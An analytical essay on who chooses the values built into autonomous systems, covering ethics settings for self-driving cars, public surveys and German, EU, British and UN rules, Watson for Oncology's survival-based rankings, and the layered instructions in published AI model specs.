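Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that letting users choose their cars' ethics settings could make the roads more dangerous for those users, even if none of them were racist. They compared a personal ethics setting, which each user chooses, with a mandatory one, which the state prescribes for every car.

A simple game illustrates the argument. Two cars get into a conflict, and chance determines which one decides the outcome. If that car is selfish, its own user suffers no harm and the other user suffers 3 units of harm. If it is impartial, its own user suffers 1 unit and the other user none. Each user must choose a setting before knowing whose car will decide.

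If both cars are impartial, I suffer 1 unit when my car decides and nothing when the other does, an average of 0.5. If both are selfish, I suffer nothing half the time and 3 units the other half, an average of 1.5. The table gives my expected harm in all four cases.

| | The other car is impartial | The other car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **My car is impartial** | 0.5 | 2 |
| **My car is selfish** | 0 | 1.5 |

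Whatever the other user does, I suffer 0.5 less by being selfish. The other user can make the same calculation, so we both choose selfishly and suffer 1.5 each instead of 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each switch to the selfish setting reduces the suffering of the person who makes it by 0.5 per conflict and increases the other person's by 1.5.

Promises wouldn't help much, because strangers in traffic can't check each other's settings. Bracanović reports in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning people to switch to selfish settings eventually, when they realise that selfish users are taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller's solution is for the state to require every car to "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

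Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises Gogoll and Müller's example, in which one car holds two people, another holds one, and only one car's occupants can survive. Under the mandatory rule, only the person travelling alone dies. If both cars are set to protect their own occupants and each is equally likely to determine who survives, either one or two people die, an average of 1.5. Anyone who is equally likely to be in any of the three seats has a one in three chance of dying under the mandatory rule and a one in two chance without it.

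The equal chance of being in any seat matters here, because someone who always drives alone would always die in this kind of conflict under the mandatory rule, but only half the time without it. Gogoll and Müller considered whether people might share cars to make themselves safer, and thought that more carpooling would not be a bad thing.

A government could also leave the choice free and charge for selfishness. In the first game, any charge above 0.5 per selfish setting per conflict makes the impartial setting cheaper, whatever the other user does. In later lecture slides, Contissa and colleagues reported preliminary results from a simulation of a similar setup. A thousand simulated users started with random knob positions and adjusted them with experience over a thousand rounds. The population became altruistic when selfish choices cost a lot, but quickly became egoistic when they cost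 little.

Insurers might impose such a charge without a special law. If they had to pay for all the harm a selfish setting does to others, they would need to collect 1.5 per conflict, three times what the setting is worth to the user. This works only if the user or the user's insurer is liable for the harm, and if courts value it properly. A rich user might also pay the premium and keep the selfish setting, which would put a price on other people's safety.

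Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings, arguing that personal settings would mostly be selfish and mandatory ones would take a life-or-death decision away from the individual. Both would use some people merely as means to save others, and Bracanović doesn't think a majority vote would make that right. Bracanović's alternative is a car with no pre-programmed rule for choosing one life over another. A German ethics commission had similarly held that nobody may offset human lives against each other.

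That can work as a ban on choosing victims in a crash. But like Daimler's refusal to rank lives, it doesn't settle how a planner should weigh everyday risks. Even in a car without an ethics setting, the planner still assigns a weight to the risk to its occupants.

### Pedestrians don't get a knob

The game assumes that everyone has a car and an equal chance of being the one who decides. Pedestrians and cyclists have no setting to choose, so when a car meets a pedestrian, the car's setting always determines the outcome. With the same harms as in the game, an impartial car's user suffers 1 unit and the pedestrian none, while a selfish car's user suffers none and the pedestrian 3.

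Let q be the share of a car user's conflicts that involve pedestrians or cyclists. If all cars are impartial, the user's expected harm is

0.5 × (1 − q) + 1 × q

and if all cars are selfish, it is

1.5 × (1 − q) + 0 × q

| Share of conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists | Car user's harm if all cars are impartial | Car user's harm if all cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.625 | 1.125 |
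| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.875 | 0.375 |

Above 50%, car users as a group are better off when every car is selfish. In a city centre full of pedestrians, they would have no selfish reason to vote for a mandatory impartial rule. The rule would still reduce the total harm in each conflict with a pedestrian from 3 units to 1, but pedestrians would get all the benefit and car users would be worse off.

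People who walk as often as they ride are in a better position to agree. If someone is the pedestrian in half of these conflicts and the car user in the other half, their harm is 0.5 under the impartial rule and 1.5 under the selfish one, as in the game between two cars. Gogoll and Müller's argument from self-interest works for this person but not for a commuter who never walks. A child who never rides in a car has the most to gain from a mandatory rule but has no setting to choose. Gogoll and Müller left open whether "all people affected" should include pedestrians or only people in vehicles.

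So the case for a public rule has to rest partly on fairness to people who bear the risk without choosing it, not only on what car users would want for themselves. Santoni de Sio and Fossa reach this conclusion by considering another kind of autonomy, people's power to influence collective decisions about transport. Other road users can't influence a driver's private setting, so they suggest giving final authority to a parliament or another body that represents everyone.

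A public rule could leave users some choice by capping the occupant weight at 1 and letting them set it lower. Millar's Steve, who would risk death for a child, could still choose an altruistic setting. The cap would also remove the prisoner's dilemma, because nobody could choose a selfish setting. Passengers would remain a difficulty, since a parent who picks an altruistic setting also picks it for the children in the back.

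The cap might not need to be as low as 1 to prevent the worst outcomes. In the two-car game, a car with an occupant weight of 2 counts its own user's 1 unit as 2, which is still less than the other user's 3, so it makes the same choice as an impartial car. But in the braking example, a weight of 2 is enough to make the car swerve towards the cyclist, so a regulator would need to know which kind of conflict is more common.

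### What people approve of and what they would buy

Gogoll and Müller assume that most people would choose selfishly, and some evidence supports this. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015. Participants earned 25 cents each, and the researchers excluded those who failed a simple attention check, typically about 10%.

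| Study | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save a single pedestrian? | 23% approved on average |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if a family member is riding with you? (out of 100) | Median 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
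| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points between different programs? | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for buying |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? (out of 100) | Average below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy the car? (out of 100) | Median 59 without regulation, 21 with it |

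People wanted others to have cars that minimise deaths, but preferred their own car to protect its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a law could increase deaths overall if it put people off buying automated cars that are safer in other ways.

The surveys are better evidence for the prisoner's dilemma than for any particular occupant weight. A person who would sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians has an occupant weight below 10, but that weight could be 1 or 6. Few people approved of the sacrifice to save only one pedestrian, which suggests that many would let a car break ties in its passenger's favour, so the respondents who approved in Study 1 may be less impartial than they sound.

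The purchase figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Participants had to imagine that a car would certainly kill them, and sometimes a relative too, then say whether they would buy it. A real buyer would compare slightly different risks of a very unlikely event. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap between 59 and 21 reflected opinion when the issue was very new to the public and might not last. Still, Bracanović cites a separate poll in which 64% said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves, so most people might not set the knob to altruist.

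### How to ask

How selfishly people choose may depend on whether they decide in advance or while driving. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, Celso de Melo and colleagues (2019) ran experiments with 1,225 volunteers, who chose between their own comfort and the common good, such as whether to run a car's air conditioning at the environment's expense. Participants who programmed an automated car in advance chose the cooperative option more often than those who decided as if they were driving. The researchers suggest that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people think more about wider goals. What people programmed also depended on their past experience, so they might stop cooperating if most other cars on the road were programmed selfishly.

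*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they gave a machine explicit rules about what to report for each roll, about 75% were. But when they set the machine's goal on a dial from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and so didn't have to tell it to lie, more than 84% cheated. Cheating also rose when people instructed the machine by choosing the data it learned from.

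Deciding in advance seems to make people more considerate, while giving vague instructions lets them benefit from bad behaviour without asking for it outright. A good control would therefore let people choose particular actions before the trip. "Leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres, even if you have to wait 30 seconds" is a better setting than "assertive", because a driver who wants the car to pass closely would have to ask for that explicitly.

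By this standard, the American speed profiles do badly. "Hurry" and "Mad Max" each set a goal, and the driver can pick one without asking the car to break the speed limit. Learning from drivers' interventions may be worse, because the driver doesn't have to ask for anything. The European margin does better, because drivers have to ask for a stated amount over the limit on each trip.

Users set the ethical knob before any crash, which is the right time to choose. But the knob is also a dial between two goals, much like the one that produced so much cheating. The word "egoist" might embarrass a few people into choosing a more moderate setting, but a marketing department could remove that embarrassment by renaming the position "family protection". A maker could instead show, for each position, how many occupants and how many cyclists the car would seriously injure in a thousand encounters like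 the braking example.

Neither experiment involved physical danger, and people may choose differently when a cyclist's life is at stake instead of a few coins or a cool car. A maker could test this in a simulator by having one group of users choose the machine's behaviour with a vague dial and a similar group choose from the same range by answering concrete questions. It could then compare how much risk each group imposes on others.

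## Rules set by governments and public consultation

If users would choose selfish settings for their cars and manufacturers would supply them, a legislature can take the decision away from both, an approach Germany tried first.

### The German commission

The German transport minister appointed the fourteen-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to write ethical guidelines. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired it. Its members included academics, an auxiliary bishop, a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development and the president of the German automobile club. The list of members includes nobody from a cyclists' or pedestrians' organisation.

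The commission wrote 20 rules. It said that cars should, first of all, drive defensively enough to avoid dilemmas. In unavoidable crashes, rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. Rule 9 bans "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

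Those last two positions are hard to combine. The commission started from a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court on hijacked planes, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that treats them as mere instruments. But engineers program a car before anyone knows who its victims will be. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, the commission reasoned, the program was in the interest of even the person the car later kills, much as compulsory vaccination is in the interest of the few it harms. The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It added that when several people are already in imminent danger, saving as many as possible might be reasonable. It admitted that its members hadn't reached a consensus.

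The condition in the vaccination argument is also stricter than it may seem. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists a year.

| | Occupants killed | Pedestrians and cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Software A | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| Software B | 20 | 44 | 64 |

B saves the most lives, but it isn't in pedestrians' interest. A makes everyone safer, though not equally, so it fails the commission's condition as written. A weaker condition, that nobody's risk may go up, would allow A and exclude B. The argument probably needs only this weaker condition, since vaccines don't protect everyone equally either.

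Under the last part of Rule 9, people who help create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". The rule doesn't define who is non-involved. Someone sitting outside a café clearly is, but a cyclist is harder to classify, because cyclists take part in traffic while adding very little danger to it. The commission also held that a car's user has no duty to die for others. In its example, a car on a hillside road must either go over a cliff with its driver or head for children playing on the road. If the children count as non-involved, the two principles together leave the car no acceptable option.

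### What became binding

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act took effect in July 2021. Kirchmair (2023) translates its main provisions in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that is "designed to avoid and reduce harm" and gives human life the highest priority. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system may not apply any "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The legislature left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims, but it also didn't require manufacturers to program cars to save the larger number of people.

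A 2022 decree added the "Mercedes rule", named after the Mercedes manager's remark about saving the person inside the car. Under this rule, when a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, the protection of those others "must not be subordinated to the protection of the occupants". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, contained almost the same rule when it was adopted. It also required makers to take the vulnerability of road users into account.

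In a planner, the Mercedes rule would cap the occupant weight at 1. If the rule applied to the braking example, it would outlaw the car with a weight of 2, which swerves towards the cyclist. But the rule concerns danger to life when the car has no harmless option, and the quoted provisions give no figure for how likely death must be. Most driving involves much smaller risks than the 2% and 3% in that example. A car that follows a cyclist too closely because its maker gave the occupants' time a high value may never trigger the rule. The cap also doesn't settle whether two passengers count twice as much as one.

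Kirchmair mainly objects that the German law doesn't settle whether a car should steer away from five people if it would then hit one. Without a rule, private companies continue to decide. Kirchmair leans towards protecting the larger group, because planners compare probabilities of harm instead of picking people to kill. Road users would also prefer this if they didn't know which group they would be in. As with the mandatory ethics setting, this reasoning works best for people who face similar dangers.

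Kirchmair also argues that legislators who want to control software have to "put numbers in the law". That seems right. The Mercedes rule comes closer to this than the rest of the German provisions because it implies a number, though only for emergencies.

A regulator could test a learned policy against these rules without understanding the network. Testers could check the ban on personal characteristics by running the same simulated emergency twice and changing only the pedestrian's apparent age. The pedestrian would have to move identically both times, because a car may have good reason to expect a child to run. They could check the cap with the simulator test for a hidden occupant weight.

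The commission wanted a neutral body to collect important scenarios, including those from cars that learn while driving. Under the German decree, the federal motor authority bases its test scenarios on a catalogue that the maker supplies. If the catalogue contains few emergencies of this kind, the authority has little basis for choosing tests that cover them.

### Europe, Britain and the United Nations

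Later public bodies wrote less about whom a car may endanger and more about how safe it must be. In 2020 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles. The report's first author was Jean-François Bonnefon, who had also led the surveys on sacrificing passengers. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, summarise two of the recommendations, that automated vehicles should cause less harm than conventional driving and that authorities should consider carefully when a car may break a traffic rule. According to Kirchmair, the group declined to solve every dilemma, partly because it might be difficult for a car that normally minimises risk to switch to a dilemma mode. The group wanted the public to help decide such cases.

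Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles after consulting organisations that represent industry, road users and road safety. The principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

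The United Nations rules, which apply from Level 3 upwards, use nearly the same standard. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), makers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do so mainly through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail tests.

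The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, with a version for each of two treaties. Under one treaty, a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Under the other treaty, countries are expected to start writing some or all of the rules into national law, according to a US notice in the Federal Register.

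| Rules | What they govern | How to check a learned policy | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German law and decree | Conduct in emergencies | Stage emergencies and change one feature at a time | In force |
| EU approval regulation | Conduct in emergencies, among other things | The same | In force |
| EU expert group | Mostly outcomes and process | Compare injuries with those from human driving | Advice only |
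| Britain's Act | Outcomes, and conduct where traffic law applies | Compare crashes and offences with those of careful drivers | Passed, with full operation planned for 2027 |
| UN rules | Process, with an outcome as the target | Audit the safety case, repeat tests and monitor cars in use | Adopted by the forum, but the regulation is not yet in force |

Rules about outcomes are attractive because they apply whether a person or a training run produced the behaviour. But outcomes are slow to measure. If careful drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. After a major software update, the fleet's rate would be uncertain again. Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner, which is one reason to monitor cars after approval.

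Software B could also meet a target for total deaths while killing more pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do. To see this, a regulator would have to ask for separate figures for occupants, cyclists and pedestrians.

"Competent and careful" is open to interpretation too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal from May 2026 that, under the UN guidance, makers should explain how they apply the phrase. A maker could compare its car with a model of a good driver or define the behaviour it expects, and would have to allow for national differences. The 18 experts who watched the cyclist video couldn't agree on whether to pass, though presumably all of them thought they were describing competent driving. Under a process rule, the maker first says what counts as competent driving, and an auditor then decides whether that answer is good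 enough.

### Forty million decisions

Another way to fill these gaps is to ask the public. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues built an online game about cars with failed brakes. Players chose who should die in each of 13 crashes. In one, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

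A single answer to that case reveals little, because the groups differ in age, in whether they obey the signal, and in whether they are inside the car. The game therefore varied the characters at random. For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more often players spared characters who had it than characters who didn't, averaging over all other features. They had about 40 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

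Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people who crossed legally and people of higher social status, and slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. But they were judging other people's cars, and Bonnefon's surveys suggest they might have answered differently as buyers.

The preferences varied between countries, which fell into three broad groups. The preference for the young was weaker in a group that included Japan and several other Asian countries. In a group made up largely of Latin American countries and countries with French influence, players had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women over men. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards people who crossed illegally. The gap between how players treated high-status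 and homeless characters was wider in countries with more unequal incomes. These averages may not hold for whole countries, because the players chose to take part in an online game and many were young, educated men.

Critics say such crashes almost never happen, and Reed and colleagues cite the complaint that the game drew attention away from wider ethical questions. Bonnefon and two other Moral Machine researchers, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, later replied with the example of bull bars, the metal bars on the front of some cars. They protect the people inside but make collisions worse for pedestrians. No driver with a bull bar faces a trolley problem, but over many crashes the bars change who dies, so regulators have restricted them. The example is a good defence of asking who should bear risk, but it doesn't make the game's results usable in a planner, which has to weigh small risks instead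 of certain deaths.

Critics also object that popularity doesn't make a preference right. Kirchmair adds that philosophers designed the trolley cases for a different purpose. Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson took the right answer in each case as given and tried to explain it. Most people would divert a tram from five people to one, but wouldn't push a man off a bridge to stop it, though either act would kill one person to save five. A survey that finds support for saving five people in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another. Kirchmair still thinks ignoring the public altogether would be a mistake.

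Awad and colleagues noted that the German ban on weighing age conflicts with players' strong preference for sparing the young. They didn't argue that governments should follow the majority, but they said that officials who overrule such a preference should be ready to explain why. The German legislature kept the ban in 2021, nearly three years after the results were published. It had a reasonable case, since players also favoured people of high status, and few governments would want to write that preference into law.

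### Asking about a bus

For the British project Ethical Roads, Reed and colleagues surveyed people in late 2022 about a self-driving shuttle bus in a city. They collected 1,502 usable responses, mostly through Facebook. Respondents rated statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree).

| The bus should... | Average |
|---|---|
| share its data with investigators after a crash | 8.94 |
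| not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| take emergency action for a pedestrian who steps out, even if passengers risk injury | 6.96 |
| put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle | 5.23 |
| take more risks to make up for a delay | 3.39 |

The example for the second statement was a bus crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist riding at 14 mph. British drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a cyclist only if the cyclist is travelling at 10 mph or less, so respondents wanted the bus to obey the law and wait. The cyclist in the Dutch simulation was riding at 5 km/h, well under that limit.

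People seem more willing to put passengers at risk for a pedestrian than for someone in another vehicle. The two statements differ in other ways, but if that preference is real, a single weight for occupants can't capture it. A quarter of people chose the midpoint and the rest were spread widely on both sides, so the 5.23 doesn't mean that the public wants strict equality.

The wording also affected the results. The researchers estimated how much people cared about eight values by adding up their answers to related statements. Legality scored low, apparently because some of its statements asked about breaking a rule to prevent a crash or let an emergency vehicle pass. When 15 people ranked the same values directly in two London workshops, legality came third, just behind the safety of others and trust. Some participants wanted the bus to always obey the law, but changed their minds when one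 of them thought of a traffic light stuck on red.

The researchers drew several "red lines" from this, including that all road users should get equal protection and that taking risks to save time is unacceptable. Taken literally, the rule against taking risks to save time would stop the bus, because driving faster than a crawl always trades some safety for time. One workshop participant recalled a human-driven bus that had edged into a blocked junction: "if he hadn't edged out, I'd still be on the bus!" Equal protection could mean giving everyone's risk the same weight or making everyone's risk the same, and planners built on those two ideas sometimes choose different paths.

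Reed and colleagues want to turn such preferences into "ethical goal functions", mathematical descriptions of what a community expects from its vehicles. These could differ between places and change over time, and makers could still offer sporty or comfortable modes within the functions' limits. A government agency would oversee the functions, so that dissatisfied people could respond by voting. As a next step, the researchers suggest showing people simulated driving and asking whether it is acceptable. The answers could provide the numbers the red lines lack. For example, if most people in a town rejected any pass closer than 1.5 metres, engineers could program that distance and inspectors could measure it.

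### What users gain as citizens

Public rules give pedestrians and cyclists a say in how cars drive, but they benefit car users less. A driver can change one car immediately by switching from Standard to Chill, but a citizen who wants all cars to drive that way has to persuade a government, which may then have to persuade other governments in a UN forum.

So far, citizens have gained the most influence over the rarest cases. German law forbids a car to weigh a victim's age in an unavoidable crash, but its provisions on dilemmas don't specify how much weight a car should give its occupants in ordinary traffic. Manufacturers still make most everyday choices, within the limits of traffic law and what an auditor will accept. Europe's dispute over speed margins is an exception. Numbers helped there because governments could argue publicly about 50%, 10% or zero, and voters could understand what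 each would allow.

A user with unusual values loses something under any shared rule, but how much depends on the form of the rule. The Mercedes rule sets only an upper limit, so Millar's Steve could still have an altruistic car if a maker offered one. The ban on using personal characteristics is less flexible, so an 80-year-old passenger who would risk death for a child but not for another adult can't have a car that acts on that difference. Most Moral Machine players also preferred to spare the young, so the law overrides a widespread view as well as a personal one.

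In one London workshop, a participant wanted the bus to stop for a dog even if that injured people on board. The German rules would not let anyone choose this. The commission opposed making automated driving compulsory, partly because free people may make choices that others consider unreasonable. Someone who disagrees with the software can therefore still drive an ordinary car, provided they are able to drive.

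## Medical advice systems and AI assistants

When software gives a cancer patient treatment options, its maker has already decided what counts as a good result, and the patient may not know that anyone made a choice. The same is true for a robotaxi passenger. But most of the consequences of treatment fall on the patient, so letting patients set the priorities doesn't endanger other people the way letting passengers set them could endanger a cyclist. A doctor is also usually involved, and the patient has some time to think.

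### What Watson put first

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The system read a patient's records and sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall, quoted in *Ethics of medical AI* by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, describes it as ranking the options by statistics on "disease-free survival".

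McDougall argued in 2019 that ranking treatments by survival involves a value judgement. The ranking suits a terminally ill patient who wants more chemotherapy, but not one who would rather be comfortable. McDougall also worried that doctors and patients would take the top-ranked treatment for the right answer, without noticing that somebody had chosen what to rank by.

Even ranking treatments by "survival" involves choosing a measure. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, so a treatment that delays a relapse can rank above one that gives a longer life.

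Suppose a patient has three options. The figures are invented, and a "hard month" is one dominated by side effects or hospital stays.

| Treatment | Average survival | Hard months |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive chemotherapy | 24 months | 12 |
| Milder chemotherapy | 18 months | 3 |
| Comfort care | 14 months | 0 |

Ranked by survival, intensive chemotherapy comes first. Now let the patient say how much a hard month is worth compared with an ordinary one, and call that weight w. Each treatment's score is

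ordinary months + w × hard months

| Patient's weight w | Intensive | Milder | Comfort care | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 18 | 14 | Intensive |
| 0.5 | 18 | 16.5 | 14 | Intensive |
| 0.2 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 14 | Milder |
| −0.5 | 6 | 13.5 | 14 | Comfort care |

The weight w is the value a patient gives a month in hospital relative to a month at home. It is negative for patients who consider a month in hospital worse than no month at all. The ranking of the options changes when w falls below a third, and again when it falls below minus a third. A maker that leaves out the patient's weight and ranks by survival is still using a weight of 1, which counts a month in hospital as equal to a month at home.

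A single weight can't express everything a patient cares about. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives the example of Alice, who would put up with severe discomfort to live long enough to see her granddaughter born. If chemotherapy won't keep her alive until the birth, she loses her reason for choosing it. She needs to know her chance of being alive on a particular date, which average survival doesn't show. Her doctor would need to know more than what a system was trained to optimise before deciding whether to follow its advice. The paper goes too far, though, in concluding that knowing what the system optimises is no help in that decision, since a patient with a weight of 0.2 has good reason to distrust a ranking that assumes 1.

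### The doctor can still adjust

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused advice with decisions, because Watson gave advice and the doctor and patient still decided together. A study of Chinese lung cancer patients, *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations*, gives this reply some support. When a doctor selected a treatment, Watson showed its survival rate, how often it caused side effects, and the evidence for recommending it. A doctor with that information could tell the patient in the example that the milder treatment might suit them better.

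McDougall had anticipated this reply and objected that patients' values should shape the ranking from the start, instead of being considered only after the list is finished. Di Nucci answered that this concern applies to human doctors too, who also shouldn't press patients or frame their choices. That is fair, but doctors differ, and a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask for a second opinion. The patient may get the same list again if the second doctor uses the same software.

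In their later chapter, Di Nucci and two colleagues accept that the line between advice and decisions can blur. Watson produced its own list of priorities, so hospitals could use it in many ways, from giving the list very little weight to letting Watson decide. IBM's marketing stressed that Watson agreed with doctors in the vast majority of cases, leaving experts free to concentrate on delivering care. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that this seems to encourage hospitals to delegate more than advice.

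In an Indian study, Watson agreed with specialists in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81.0% of colon cancer cases, and a Thai study found 83% agreement overall. A case counted as agreement if the specialists' choice appeared anywhere in Watson's green or amber sections. IBM funded the Indian study, and IBM employees co-wrote the Thai one. High agreement also doesn't resolve McDougall's objection, because if doctors rank treatments by survival too, they will agree with Watson about a treatment that the patient would have turned down.

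Di Nucci also argued that machine learning is well placed to take account of each patient's values, and better placed than overworked oncologists. This is hard to reconcile with his concern that including the patient's point of view might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. A ranking by survival isn't purely medical either, and a maker could avoid the problem by having the software estimate months and side effects first, then apply the patient's weight in a separate step where everyone can see what it changes, as in the tables above.

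*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) suggests measuring Watson's effect by "value-congruence", a measure from research on patient decision aids of how well patients' choices match their own values. A hospital could ask patients what matters most to them, show half of them a ranked list of treatments and the other half the same list unranked, and compare what they choose. If McDougall is right, patients who saw the ranking will more often choose a treatment that doesn't fit their values.

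In ordinary practice, the doctor still brings the patient's values into the decision. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* describes a conversation in which the clinician asks what is most important to the patient, explains the risks and benefits of each option, and helps the patient choose. When software ranks the options, the patient depends on the doctor to question the ranking. Doctors then need to know what to do when they disagree with the software, which is the subject of *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026).

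Patients can also ask a general AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude instead of a doctor. They can tell it that they value a month in hospital at a fifth of a month at home and ask it to rank their options accordingly. This gives them more direct control than Watson offered, but the assistant also follows other people's instructions.

### Who can change which rule

An AI assistant is a learned policy, and its maker trains it towards the conduct a written document describes. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and revised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

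According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the rules and boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that root-level rules come only from the Model Spec. Users can override user-level rules by explicitly asking, while guidelines are weaker defaults that users can override even by implication.

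Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors, so the machines had some part in writing their own rules. Anthropic distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. It may give Claude more detailed guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, as long as they don't conflict with the constitution.

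| Who decides | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Root-level rules, for example against exposing private personal information | Hard constraints, for example against giving meaningful help with bioweapons attacks |
| A business that deploys the model | How its application works, and many defaults | Tone, permitted topics, and explicit content on suitable platforms |
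| The user | User-level rules and guidelines | Some remaining defaults, for example by asking for blunt feedback |

The bioweapons example comes from Fortune (2026), and the list of what businesses can change from *Claude's New Constitution*, a guide for engineers.

The middle layer can make a large difference to a patient. Suppose an insurer builds a treatment adviser on one of these models and tells it to discuss only treatments that the insurer covers, which don't include the milder chemotherapy. The patient enters a weight of 0.2. The adviser applies it correctly and puts intensive chemotherapy first, scoring it 14.4 against 14 for comfort care. But the insurer's list has changed the result, and users usually can't see a business's instructions. Honesty and care both seem to require the adviser to mention that other treatments exist. Whether it does so will depend on how it was trained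 to balance those values against the insurer's instructions.

In October, OpenAI also moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from root level to user level. Side effects often fall on people other than the user, so the change could let users weaken a protection for others. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports an assessment by Anthropic's Opus model that the move makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

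The Model Spec is cautious about inferred preferences, which Tesla hopes to learn from its drivers. OpenAI wants its model to use past conversations and other context, but warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made. A car would make the same mistake if it inferred from ten quiet trips that its driver likes speeding.

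### What publication tells users

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that AI developers around the world have begun publishing model specs, which set out rules for their assistants, although little independent guidance exists on how to write them. Publishing these documents is an improvement on the practice of carmakers, who keep their cost functions secret. Users can point to a rule when an assistant ignores it, and critics can argue with a rule before anyone gets hurt.

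Publishing an AI system's rules can also show whose interests come first. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany credits Anthropic with disclosing awkward points, such as that its own interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators.

But the documents contain nothing like an occupant weight. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. This leaves users unsure how the model will resolve those conflicts, just as a cyclist would be unsure how much room to expect from a car whose maker promised only safety, courtesy and progress.

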